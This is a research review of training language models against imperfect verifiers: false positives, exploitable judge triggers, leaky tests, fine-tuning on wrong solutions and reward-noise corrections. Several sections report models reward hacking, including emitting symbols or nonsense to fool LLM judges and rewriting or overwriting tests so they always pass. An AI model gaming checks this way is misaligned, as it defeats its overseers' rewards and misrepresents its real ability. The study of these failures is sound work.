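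The test should also be newer than the model. New competitions qualify but are small, so a team has to combine several and sample many responses per problem. Arithmetic problems can be generated in any number, but they cover little of what models learn from web questions. In the broad subjects where silver data has looked most useful, the usual tests are older than many of the models. MMLU-Pro, for example, came out in 2024, before the Qwen3 models that *General-Reasoner* trained.

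## False positives that a model does or does not learn to exploit

A model starts to exploit a systematic false positive when a trigger, such as a stock phrase, symbol or answer format, earns a reward and training makes that trigger more likely. The reward then rises while the model gets no better at the task, or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

A verifier can accept more of a model's responses even as the model becomes less accurate. Suppose it accepts 50% of responses and 10% of those are wrong, so the model is right 45% of the time. If acceptance rises to 60% and the wrong share to 30%, the model is right only 42% of the time. Moya and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which, other things being equal, training favours wrong responses more strongly as their share of accepted responses grows.

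### When a trigger spreads

For a trigger to spread, the model has to produce it sometimes, and it has to earn rewards more often than the model's other responses do. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine both conditions in one score:

score = p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the share of responses that contain the trigger. The verifier accepts a share f of those responses and a share q of all responses. The fraction is the average advantage of a response with the trigger.

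A judge might accept responses containing a certain trigger 60% of the time. On hard questions, where the judge accepts 20% of all responses, the trigger's average advantage is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.4, or +1.0, so training makes the trigger more common. On easy questions, where the judge accepts 65% of all responses, the average advantage is about −0.1, so training makes the trigger rarer.

Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters against seven language-model judges and tried to predict which of 14 known triggers it would exploit first. They used the simpler product p × f, measured before training. In the main experiment, the model exploited a judge in 12 runs, all on hard questions. The first trigger it exploited was the one with the highest product in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

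The untrained model almost never wrote any of these triggers, which dominated only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the team fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. Three control runs without such examples led to no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment is good evidence about which trigger a model starts using first, but gives little idea of how often a model would find one unaided.

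### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier to compare the effects of those errors. They trained two base models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, with four responses per question and new questions at every step. The table shows pass@1 on 500 fresh questions after training. Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2.

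| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong responses | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct responses | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct responses in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
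| Accepts any response with a certain programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, with OLMo's 80.0 as the main exception. Rejecting a common format did almost no lasting harm because the models learned to avoid it.

Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong response, so J was close to zero and the rewards carried almost no information. The plateau also represents less improvement than it appears to, because sampling less randomly was enough to raise the untrained Qwen model's score to 53.3, only 11 points below its score after training with the polite word as a trigger.

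The two words had such different effects because each brought its own style of response. The models still worked through the sum with the polite word, but with the programming term they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. As a result, the Qwen model lost abilities it had before training, and its pass@16 fell from 86.2 to 4.0.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

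C(t) = the average true advantage of responses that contain t

The true advantage comes from the perfect verifier, so C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. The team tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one OLMo run for each. Common phrases with a negative C(t) tended to cause collapse, while phrases with a positive C(t) tended to cause a plateau. Rarer phrases with a negative C(t) usually died out. Two of the published examples had almost the same C(t), −0.13 and −0.14. The first phrase appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses, and accuracy ended at 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy reached 89%.

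An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the programming term, and its training looked the same as with a perfect verifier.

How often the trigger is rewarded also matters. When the programming term earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models did not learn to use it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. In the 50% case, genuine attempts probably came to be rewarded more often than the trigger before it had become common. Both models started with about 20% of their answers correct, so the trigger was initially rewarded more often, but accuracy was rising towards 90%. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the 50% result to a conditional advantage that was too low. That can't be right, because C(t) depends on the true rewards and stays the same however often the trigger is rewarded.

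The same three outcomes appeared in runs with other random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But every experiment used arithmetic and deliberately planted errors, so the results show that these outcomes are possible but not how often real verifiers cause them.

### Training against a judge

Huang and colleagues observed exploitation without planting any false positives. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, first with a rule-based verifier alone and then with judges that reviewed the answers the rules had rejected. One judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and another was the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. The fine-tuning had made it more accurate in a fixed test.

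The fine-tuned judge's verdicts diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 steps because the model had learned to submit a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text instead of an answer. The training reward rose sharply, while the reward according to GPT-4o later fell steeply. When training used the rules or the original judge, the two rewards stayed close.

Each run's best checkpoint averaged 55.0 with the rules, 57.3 with the original judge and 55.6 with the fine-tuned judge across six mathematics tests. These scores do not reflect most of the damage, because the run with the fine-tuned judge collapsed after its best checkpoint.

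The team repeated the experiment on the web questions in WebInstruct-verified. The rewards diverged sooner, after about 200 steps. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 41.4 after training with rules and 35.9 after training with the fine-tuned judge, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training. With *General-Reasoner*'s own verifier as the judge, it scored 45.0. The test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but the gap between the two rewards is clear evidence of exploitation.

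Huang and colleagues' model exploited the fine-tuned judge, which was more accurate, but not the original. They suspect the model was too weak to exploit the original, which also accepted many nonsense answers in a fixed test. Lyu and colleagues tested both judges with the same starting models and found a more specific reason: the fine-tuned judge accepted two of the triggers on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard questions, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

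Some judges resist such attacks. Huang and colleagues also trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

### Training against weak tests

Zhang's study of leaky unit tests found much milder results. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 MBPP programming tasks, with five random seeds and 400 steps each, rewarding one group using the original tests and the other using the much larger extended set. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and criteria before collecting the data.

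The first group earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the second. But on 292 tasks that neither group had trained on, it scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Most of the extra reward therefore had no visible effect on ability, good or bad. Some of it was also deserved, since the hand audit had found real bugs in only about half of the false positives.

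Zhang describes the process as selection, not learning. On this view, the weak tests pick out wrong programs that the model already writes, and training does not teach it to look for gaps in the tests. The lack of growth in false positives over the 400 steps fits, and so do two other findings:

- Zhang picked out 11 recurring wrong outputs. For nine of them, untrained models produced the output at least as often, among programs that only the original tests accepted, as trained models did.
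- In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 faulty programs were different, so the model had not settled on one that it knew would pass.

Training could have reinforced these errors. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update favored only incorrect programs.

The experiment had limited power to reveal harm. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. Even with the extended tests, they improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks and less than 2 on a second benchmark. Zhang's one-sided 95% limit allows a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of their improvement. Zhang also ran two of the three model families for 800 steps and again saw no growth in false positives, but for the Llama model, the longer run would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.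 Larger models and longer tasks remain untested.

### One wrong answer on many questions

A gap in one task's tests usually lets through a mistake that would fail on other tasks, whereas a meaningless symbol can pass a judge on any question. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this difference using a model small enough that the probability of every possible response could be calculated. The model had about 100,000 parameters and learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer, which kept its error rate fixed while the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

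Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the rewarded responses. After training, they made up 2.5% when each wrong answer was rewarded on only one question, and an average of 16.0% when the same wrong answer was rewarded on all 64. In the second case, the figure ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

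Because all the questions train the same parameters, rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes the model more likely to give it on others. Training on questions where the verifier rejects that answer makes it less likely again. If only one question rewards the answer, training on the other 63 counteracts that reward, but this doesn't happen if every question rewards it. When the team gave each question its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether the questions rewarded the same wrong answer.

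Li and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile Zhang's results with studies that found hacking, since the gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task. They haven't tested this hypothesis on a full-sized language model. It also doesn't quite fit Zhang's results, because isolated errors became rarer in Li's small model but stayed about constant in two of Zhang's three model families.

### Exploitability and error rate

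Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. The most direct support comes from a variant of the near-miss experiment in which Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This reduced the initial error rate, but the models ended up less accurate than when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides. Among the four main judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, overall accuracy was worse than chance at predicting which triggers a model would exploit.

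The claim is about error rates measured before training. Exploitability does harm by raising the false positive rate once a model learns to exploit a trigger. The initial rate also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than it was at the start, while those with 92% or more improved it.

Their distinction between exploitable and harmless errors is also less clear than it sounds. They class Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers as errors that a model can't exploit. But those answers came from the model's own mistakes, and it earned far more reward from them than from correct answers. That looks like exploitation by the survey's own definition, even though accuracy fell gradually rather than collapsing.

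Gupta and Joshi concede that the evidence is narrow, with several central results resting on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Their claim is well supported as an explanation of collapse, but the number of errors and how often they recur still matter for losses of a few points.

### Which silver signals are exposed

Judges that write out their reasoning are the easiest to exploit, because one trigger can work on every question. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and another in which 94% of a model's outputs became the same short opening phrase. Zhang cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that a model that learns to hack its rewards can go on to misbehave beyond the training task.

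Weak tests are a greater risk when one shortcut passes many tasks than when the gaps differ from task to task. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but a program checked only whether they labelled the examples correctly. The models learned to list the labels without finding the rule, and their true performance stalled after about 250 steps while the reward kept rising. Overwriting the tests is another such shortcut, but only two of eight models that could do this learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Others picked up the habit from the solutions used to fine-tune them.

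Short web answers checked by rules are the least exposed to exploitation of the three, because a response has to match a particular answer and a wrong reference normally rewards one mistake on one question. This protection is weaker when the checker rounds generously, as the near-miss experiment shows, or when many page authors share a misconception, such as confusing average speed with final speed.

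Huang and colleagues could easily have missed this kind of exploitation in their run with rules on web questions. GPT-4o probably compared the responses with the same stored answers, so both GPT-4o and the rules would have marked a model correct if it had learned to reproduce the mistakes in those answers.

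## Fine-tuning on unchecked and wrong solutions

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so a wrong solution affects the model only as text to reproduce. Training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t of the given solution, and p is the probability that the model assigns to this token given everything before it. Every token has the same weight. In a solution of several hundred tokens, the final answer takes up only a handful, so a wrong answer changes little of what the model imitates. The model also learns any bad steps that come before a right answer.

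*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A student must choose a programme of four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. There are nine ways to do this. One solution by Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times, missed all the others, and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Another solution divided the problem into the right three cases but miscounted two of them and got 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. A filter that checks final answers keeps the first solution and discards the second, even though the second has the better method.

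Such cases are common. The team inspected 20 solutions with right answers, from two teachers, and found faulty reasoning in 6. Of 20 solutions with wrong answers, 13 had only minor problems. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) reports a larger check, which found faulty reasoning in 28% of an early GPT-3 model's right answers to questions about dates. Those questions were multiple choice, which makes lucky guesses more likely.

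### Wrong solutions from a model, right solutions from people

Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned small models on three kinds of solution: correct ones written by people, model-written ones with a right final answer, and model-written ones with a wrong final answer. Gemma-2-27B attempted each problem 64 times, and the team picked one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer per problem where possible. The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH, MBPP (programming), and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). Countdown has no human-written solutions. The table shows each model's highest accuracy.

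| Task | Model | Human, right | Model-written, wrong | Model-written, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | | 16 | 36 |
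| | Llama-3.1-8B | | 21 | 38 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | | 18 | 34 |

On GSM8K, Gemma and Llama scored 11 and 20 points higher after training on a model's wrong solutions than after training on correct human ones. The test has 1,319 questions, so gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from MATH-500 is much weaker. Taking the highest score of each run favours runs that fluctuate, and on average Llama scored 15 with wrong solutions and 17 with human ones. Qwen, which already solved 53% of the problems before training, did best with human solutions.

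Fine-tuning on human solutions was also a weak baseline. With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama scored 39 on GSM8K and 19 on MATH-500, the same as its best scores after fine-tuning on human solutions. The model therefore learned very little from these human solutions, which makes the success of the wrong solutions less surprising.

### Closeness to the model's own style

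Chandra and colleagues attribute the weakness of human solutions as training data to the style in which they are written. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH problems but only 0.57 to 0.58 on the model-written ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. A lower loss means the text is closer to what the model would have written.

To test this explanation, the team had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. On MATH-500, the paraphrases raised the best score of Gemma-2-2B from 17 to 20 and that of Gemma-2-9B from 30 to 37, above the 34 Gemma-2-9B reached with correct model-written solutions. On MBPP, paraphrasing added 5 to 18 points. The paraphrased solutions were no more correct than the originals, so the form of a solution matters.

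It is less clear which part of the form matters. Paraphrasing barely lowered the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it, from 3.996 to 3.873. In the published example, the paraphrase also ends with the final-answer line specified in the prompt, while the human solution doesn't. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to present answers correctly. Form also mattered in Rahman and colleagues' preparation of Llama, where full reasoning helped more than bare solutions.

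### Right against wrong from the same teacher

Comparing the last two columns of the table gives a better estimate of the effect of correctness, because the same teacher wrote both sets of solutions, which were similar in style and size. On GSM8K, right and wrong solutions worked equally well. On MBPP, right ones were better by 2 to 6 points, and on Countdown by 16 to 20.

Countdown may differ because its difficulty lies almost entirely in finding the right combination of numbers. A solution that misses the target doesn't demonstrate a successful search, even if its arithmetic is correct, but a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem can still have the right setup and only one calculation error. Even on Countdown, training on wrong solutions scored higher than prompting with four examples (16 to 21, compared with 6 to 16).

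Unchecked solutions are usually a mixture of right and wrong ones, and a developer must decide whether to filter them. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested the effect of filtering with teachers smaller than their students. Each teacher, a Qwen2.5 model already trained with reinforcement learning, wrote one solution to each problem in the harder part of the MATH training set. The students then learned from all the solutions, only the correct ones or only the wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and GPQA, a science test.

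| Student | Teacher | Before training | All | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Fine-tuning on only the correct solutions gave all three students their best average. (For the 14B student, the paper's text gives this average as 53.53, but the five scores average 53.18.) The correct solutions were only part of the full set, so the amount of data can't explain the result. But the 32B student's advantage comes almost entirely from a competition test with 40 problems. On the other four tests, it averaged 55.4 with correct solutions and 55.3 with all solutions.

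Yuan, Xiao and colleagues emphasise that wrong solutions alone raised average scores by 13 to 17 points, and they conclude that correctness is not essential. But all the student models were Qwen2.5 base models. Wrong solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 10.0 points, from 60.2 to 70.2, while Shao and colleagues' format reward had raised the same model's score by more, from a lower starting score. There is no comparable baseline for fine-tuning, so the gain from wrong solutions could come largely from format and from writing out the steps.

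How the teacher solved problems also mattered, apart from its accuracy. Solutions from the 1.5B teacher raised the 7B student's MATH-500 score to 71.2, while those from a 32B model that had not gone through reinforcement learning raised it only to 67.2. The two teachers were about equally accurate on that test.

### Filtering matters more when the teacher is bad

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues also tried weaker teachers. Arranging their MATH-500 results by the teacher's own accuracy shows a pattern that the averages hide.

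| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student | All solutions | Correct only | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 32.2 | 7B | 52.0 | 69.2 | +17.2 |
| 1.5B | 59.0 | 7B | 71.2 | 79.0 | +7.8 |
| 1.5B | 59.0 | 14B | 70.2 | 76.0 | +5.8 |
| 7B | 77.8 | 14B | 80.0 | 80.8 | +0.8 |
| 14B | 80.6 | 32B | 83.6 | 83.8 | +0.2 |

The gain from filtering shrinks from 17 points to almost nothing as the teacher improves. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and the paper gives both 78.8 and 80.0 for the 14B student trained on all of the 7B teacher's solutions. With the weakest teacher, training on unfiltered solutions left the student 8 points worse than before, while training on only the correct ones improved it by 9.

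The students differ between rows, so the teacher's accuracy may not be the only cause. But the pattern makes sense, because a good teacher makes fewer mistakes than a bad one, and more of its mistakes are probably slips in otherwise sound solutions rather than fundamental errors. This may also partly explain why *NaturalReasoning* found no measurable benefit from filtering a strong teacher's solutions.

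### A case where wrong solutions did great harm

The clearest evidence against training on unchecked solutions comes from reading comprehension. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answer questions from SQuAD-v2, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the solutions and tested it on BBQ, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes. Some BBQ questions give enough information for an answer. For the others, the model should reply that the text doesn't contain the answer. The table shows accuracy on questions about nationality.

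| Solutions in training | Too little information | Enough information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 68.8 |
| All | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Correct only | 80.4 | 94.5 |
| Wrong only | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Adding the wrong solutions to the correct ones lowered accuracy by 23 and 12 points. Training on wrong solutions alone ruined the model's ability to answer questions it had mostly answered correctly before. The results followed the same order on the questions about age and religion. In another experiment, the model did just as well with a fifth of the correct solutions as with all of them, so the number of solutions played little part.

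The results probably differ from those in mathematics because wrong solutions in this dataset usually demonstrate the mistake that the test measures. Each solution is short and depends on deciding what the text says and whether it contains an answer, so when the final answer is wrong, that decision is usually wrong too. Wordy answers can't explain the fall on questions with enough information, because the scoring accepted any answer that contained the right label.

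### The cost of losing data

Filtering also shrinks the training set, which can cancel the benefit of cleaner solutions. To separate the two effects, Ho and colleagues took GPT-3's right-answer solutions to date questions and removed by hand those with faulty reasoning. Student models trained on the remaining solutions scored 5 to 11% lower than models trained on all the right-answer solutions. When the team cut the unfiltered set to the same size, the models trained on sound solutions scored 5 to 8% higher.

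Both results can be true because the dataset was tiny. It had 258 training questions, and the teacher answered about 65% of such questions correctly, which leaves about 170 solutions before the manual filter and 120 after it. With so few solutions, losing any of them hurts training. The test also had only 111 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Sampling more solutions can make up for the loss. When Ho and colleagues sampled eight solutions per date question instead of one, still keeping only those with right answers, their largest student's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 83.8%. A developer with a capable teacher can therefore build a training set that is both clean and large, except on problems the teacher almost never solves.

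The best-known recent result in favour of unfiltered data comes from *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to teach reasoning models to write less. The team had a model write new solutions to 1,000 hard problems, cut many of them short, and fine-tuned the model on the result. After training on all 1,000 solutions, the model scored 50.0 on AIME 2025 and 53.3 on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. After training on only the 421 correct ones, it scored 43.3 and 33.3. The team concludes that wrong solutions still teach a model how to reason.

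The experiment changed quantity and difficulty along with correctness. Filtering for correctness removed more than half of the solutions, mainly long ones to hard problems, and the standard deviation of solution length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A fair test would have compared the 421 correct solutions with 421 others of similar length and difficulty.

Even the size of the difference is doubtful. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems, and a single score has a standard error of about 9 points. Judging by the untrained model's scores, this comparison probably used Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the paper's main results, which average 16 responses per problem, the full method gave that model 59.4 on AIME 2025 and 32.7 on HMMT 2025. The corresponding scores in the filtering comparison were 50.0 and 53.3. Both differ from the main results by more than the supposed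 effect of filtering.

Two further details limit what the result shows about wrong answers. The model scored 73.3 on AIME 2025 before this fine-tuning, and training on either set lowered that score, as a method for shortening responses might. According to the paper's formula, every training solution also ends with the correct answer, even if the reasoning before it led to a different one, so the "unfiltered" set would contain flawed reasoning but no wrong answers.

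Fan, Li and colleagues also replaced the model's own solutions with those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the scores fell to 43.3 and 26.7. This fits the idea that solutions in a model's own style are easier to learn from. But the evidence is weak, because another set of external solutions in the same comparison gave 46.6 and 50.0, close to the full method.

### Corrupting the steps on purpose

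Ordinary wrong solutions contain many good steps, which makes it hard to tell how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate. Chandra and colleagues therefore asked Gemma-2-27B for completely flawed solutions to the MATH problems. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24 for no reason. The team mixed the flawed solutions with correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

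| Share of flawed solutions | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

All these mixtures were about equally predictable to the model before training, with a loss between 0.55 and 0.59, so differences in style can't explain the decline. Training only on ordinary wrong solutions gave a score of 19, higher than training on a set with 25% flawed ones. With 100% flawed solutions, the model scored below the 12 it had without any training. Chandra and colleagues describe the result at 25% as tolerance because it still matches the score from human solutions. However, it is 5 points below the 23 from correct solutions in the same style, a drop of more than a fifth.

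Where an error occurs in a solution probably matters as much as how many solutions contain one. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but suffer from even a few errors that corrupt every later step. The loss formula may explain this, since a spreading error makes the model learn a long passage that continues from a false premise, while the tokens after an isolated slip still follow a sound method.

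An experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. The team trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze. Each training solution contained a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. For some models, the team swapped these records between mazes, so the steps had no connection to the problem. These models performed about as well as those trained on the right records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

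But the swapped solutions still ended with the right path for the maze, so a model could learn to ignore the steps and work out the path from the maze's description. Chandra's flawed solutions had wrong answers as well as wrong steps, so nothing in them pointed the model to the right result. The maze models also had no earlier training in mathematics or language that bad steps could damage. The experiment still shows that intermediate text can help a model without being valid reasoning. Even the models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct path.

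### When a model inherits the habit of cheating

Some wrong solutions do little harm in fine-tuning but become dangerous in the reinforcement learning that follows. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown game into a programming task with two files. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the solution, and the other holds the test. A model is supposed to fill in the solution, but it can also change the target or rewrite the test so it always passes. The solution is easy to check against the original problem, so the team could measure exactly how often a model cheated.

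They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) passed by manipulating the test, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a real solution. The filter relied on the same test, so it couldn't catch them. Because it removed only solutions that failed, the share of cheating was, if anything, slightly higher after filtering than before.

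Two of eight models had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, so the team fine-tuned the other six on the filtered solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. The six almost never cheated at the start. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of their responses during training and in more than 96% in a final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Gupta and Joshi therefore count two of six models as cheating. Khalifa and colleagues write that all the models learned to exploit the test, but their own results don't support this.

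This comparison is between fine-tuning on contaminated data and no fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 190 cheating solutions. A second experiment comes closer by fine-tuning three smaller models on 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. More cheats led to earlier cheating in reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a cheating rate of about 80% at every share, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% at the lowest share and 45% to 52% at the two higher ones. Llama-3.2-3B had resisted cheating when the share was 1.2%, so how much contamination a model can tolerate depends on the model.

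The fine-tuned model's way of cheating also seems to come from its training data. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that had discovered cheating without fine-tuning, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test instead, and o4-mini's solutions had included the same trick. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model this method, which it rarely used at first, and reinforcement learning then made it dominant because it always earned the reward. Khalifa and colleagues report that the model also cheated on the ordinary programming tasks in HumanEval.

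A teacher answering a web question can't change the reference answer, but if it sees that answer, as the models that rewrote WebInstruct's answers did, it can invent steps that lead to it. Such a solution passes every check of the final answer.

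## Trials of ways to repair a silver signal

Most repairs assume that the signal goes wrong in a particular way, so a repair that fixes one kind of error may do nothing for another, or make it worse. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every repair against a single kind of error. Nobody had shown that any repair could handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

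### Undoing random errors in the reward

If a verifier's errors are random, a wrong response earns FPR on average and a correct one earns FPR + J. Subtracting FPR and dividing by J turns these averages into 0 and 1, which are the rewards a perfect verifier would give:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

This is called the backward correction. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, J is 0.8. An accepted response then gets (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. The averages come out right:

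- Correct response: 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × (−0.125) = 1
- Wrong response: 0.1 × 1.125 + 0.9 × (−0.125) = 0

Any single corrected reward can still be far off, especially when J is small. The variance of a correct response's corrected reward is TPR(1 − TPR)/J². For the verifier above, the standard deviation is 0.38. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3, J is 0.3, the two corrected rewards are 2.33 and −1, and the standard deviation is 1.63. Training with this second verifier needs many more responses to average out the errors. A small error in the estimate of J also matters more when J is small.

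The correction scales and shifts all the rewards, which doesn't change the advantages in standard GRPO because GRPO subtracts the mean of the group's rewards and divides by their standard deviation. For example, if one of four responses is accepted, its advantage is 1.73 with or without the correction.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore also changes the division by the standard deviation. One option is to use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division. The other is to estimate the standard deviation of clean rewards by subtracting the variance that noise adds. For the verifier with a J of 0.8 and a model that is right half the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.39. Subtracting the 0.14 that noise contributes leaves 0.25, the variance of clean rewards.

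The team first tested the correction on random flips at known rates. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.3 and Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.7.

| FPR | FNR | J | Qwen, uncorrected → corrected | Llama, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 → 71.8 | 60.1 → 70.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 71.0 |
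| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 → 70.6 | 53.0 → 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 → 68.3 | 50.2 → 54.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 → 56.3 | 35.0 → 38.5 |

With the correction, Qwen regained between 21% and 55% of the performance it had lost to noise. Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones in three cases. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. But even a perfect correction only reproduces the clean training signal on average, so chance differences between runs may have contributed.

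The gains with Dr. GRPO may have a simpler explanation. Subtracting the group's mean cancels FPR, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, which a developer could do without estimating any error rates. The natural control would be an uncorrected run with those two settings adjusted.

In a more realistic test, the team used existing reward models with unknown error rates. To estimate those rates, they set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,500, altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and measured how often each reward model misjudged the answers. With Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics. In programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

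One of the team's own comparisons suggests how much chance may affect these results. They also ran GRPO with corrected rewards but the usual division by their standard deviation, which should give the same advantages as no correction. With one reward model, accuracy was 72.8 with this version and 76.5 without correction. Because the advantages should be the same, only chance or implementation details can explain the drop, though the team takes it as confirmation that the variance adjustment is necessary. Single gains of 2 or 3 points are therefore weak evidence. But the full correction beat no correction in all 25 comparisons, so it probably helps somewhat.

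Sampling more responses per question is a simpler way to try to average out random errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small Qwen2.5 models and found that the accuracy gap caused by noisy rewards persisted even with many more responses. In theory, the extra sampling should have worked, since Rad and colleagues predict that a verifier with a positive J only slows learning.

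### A correction that needs only the false negative rate

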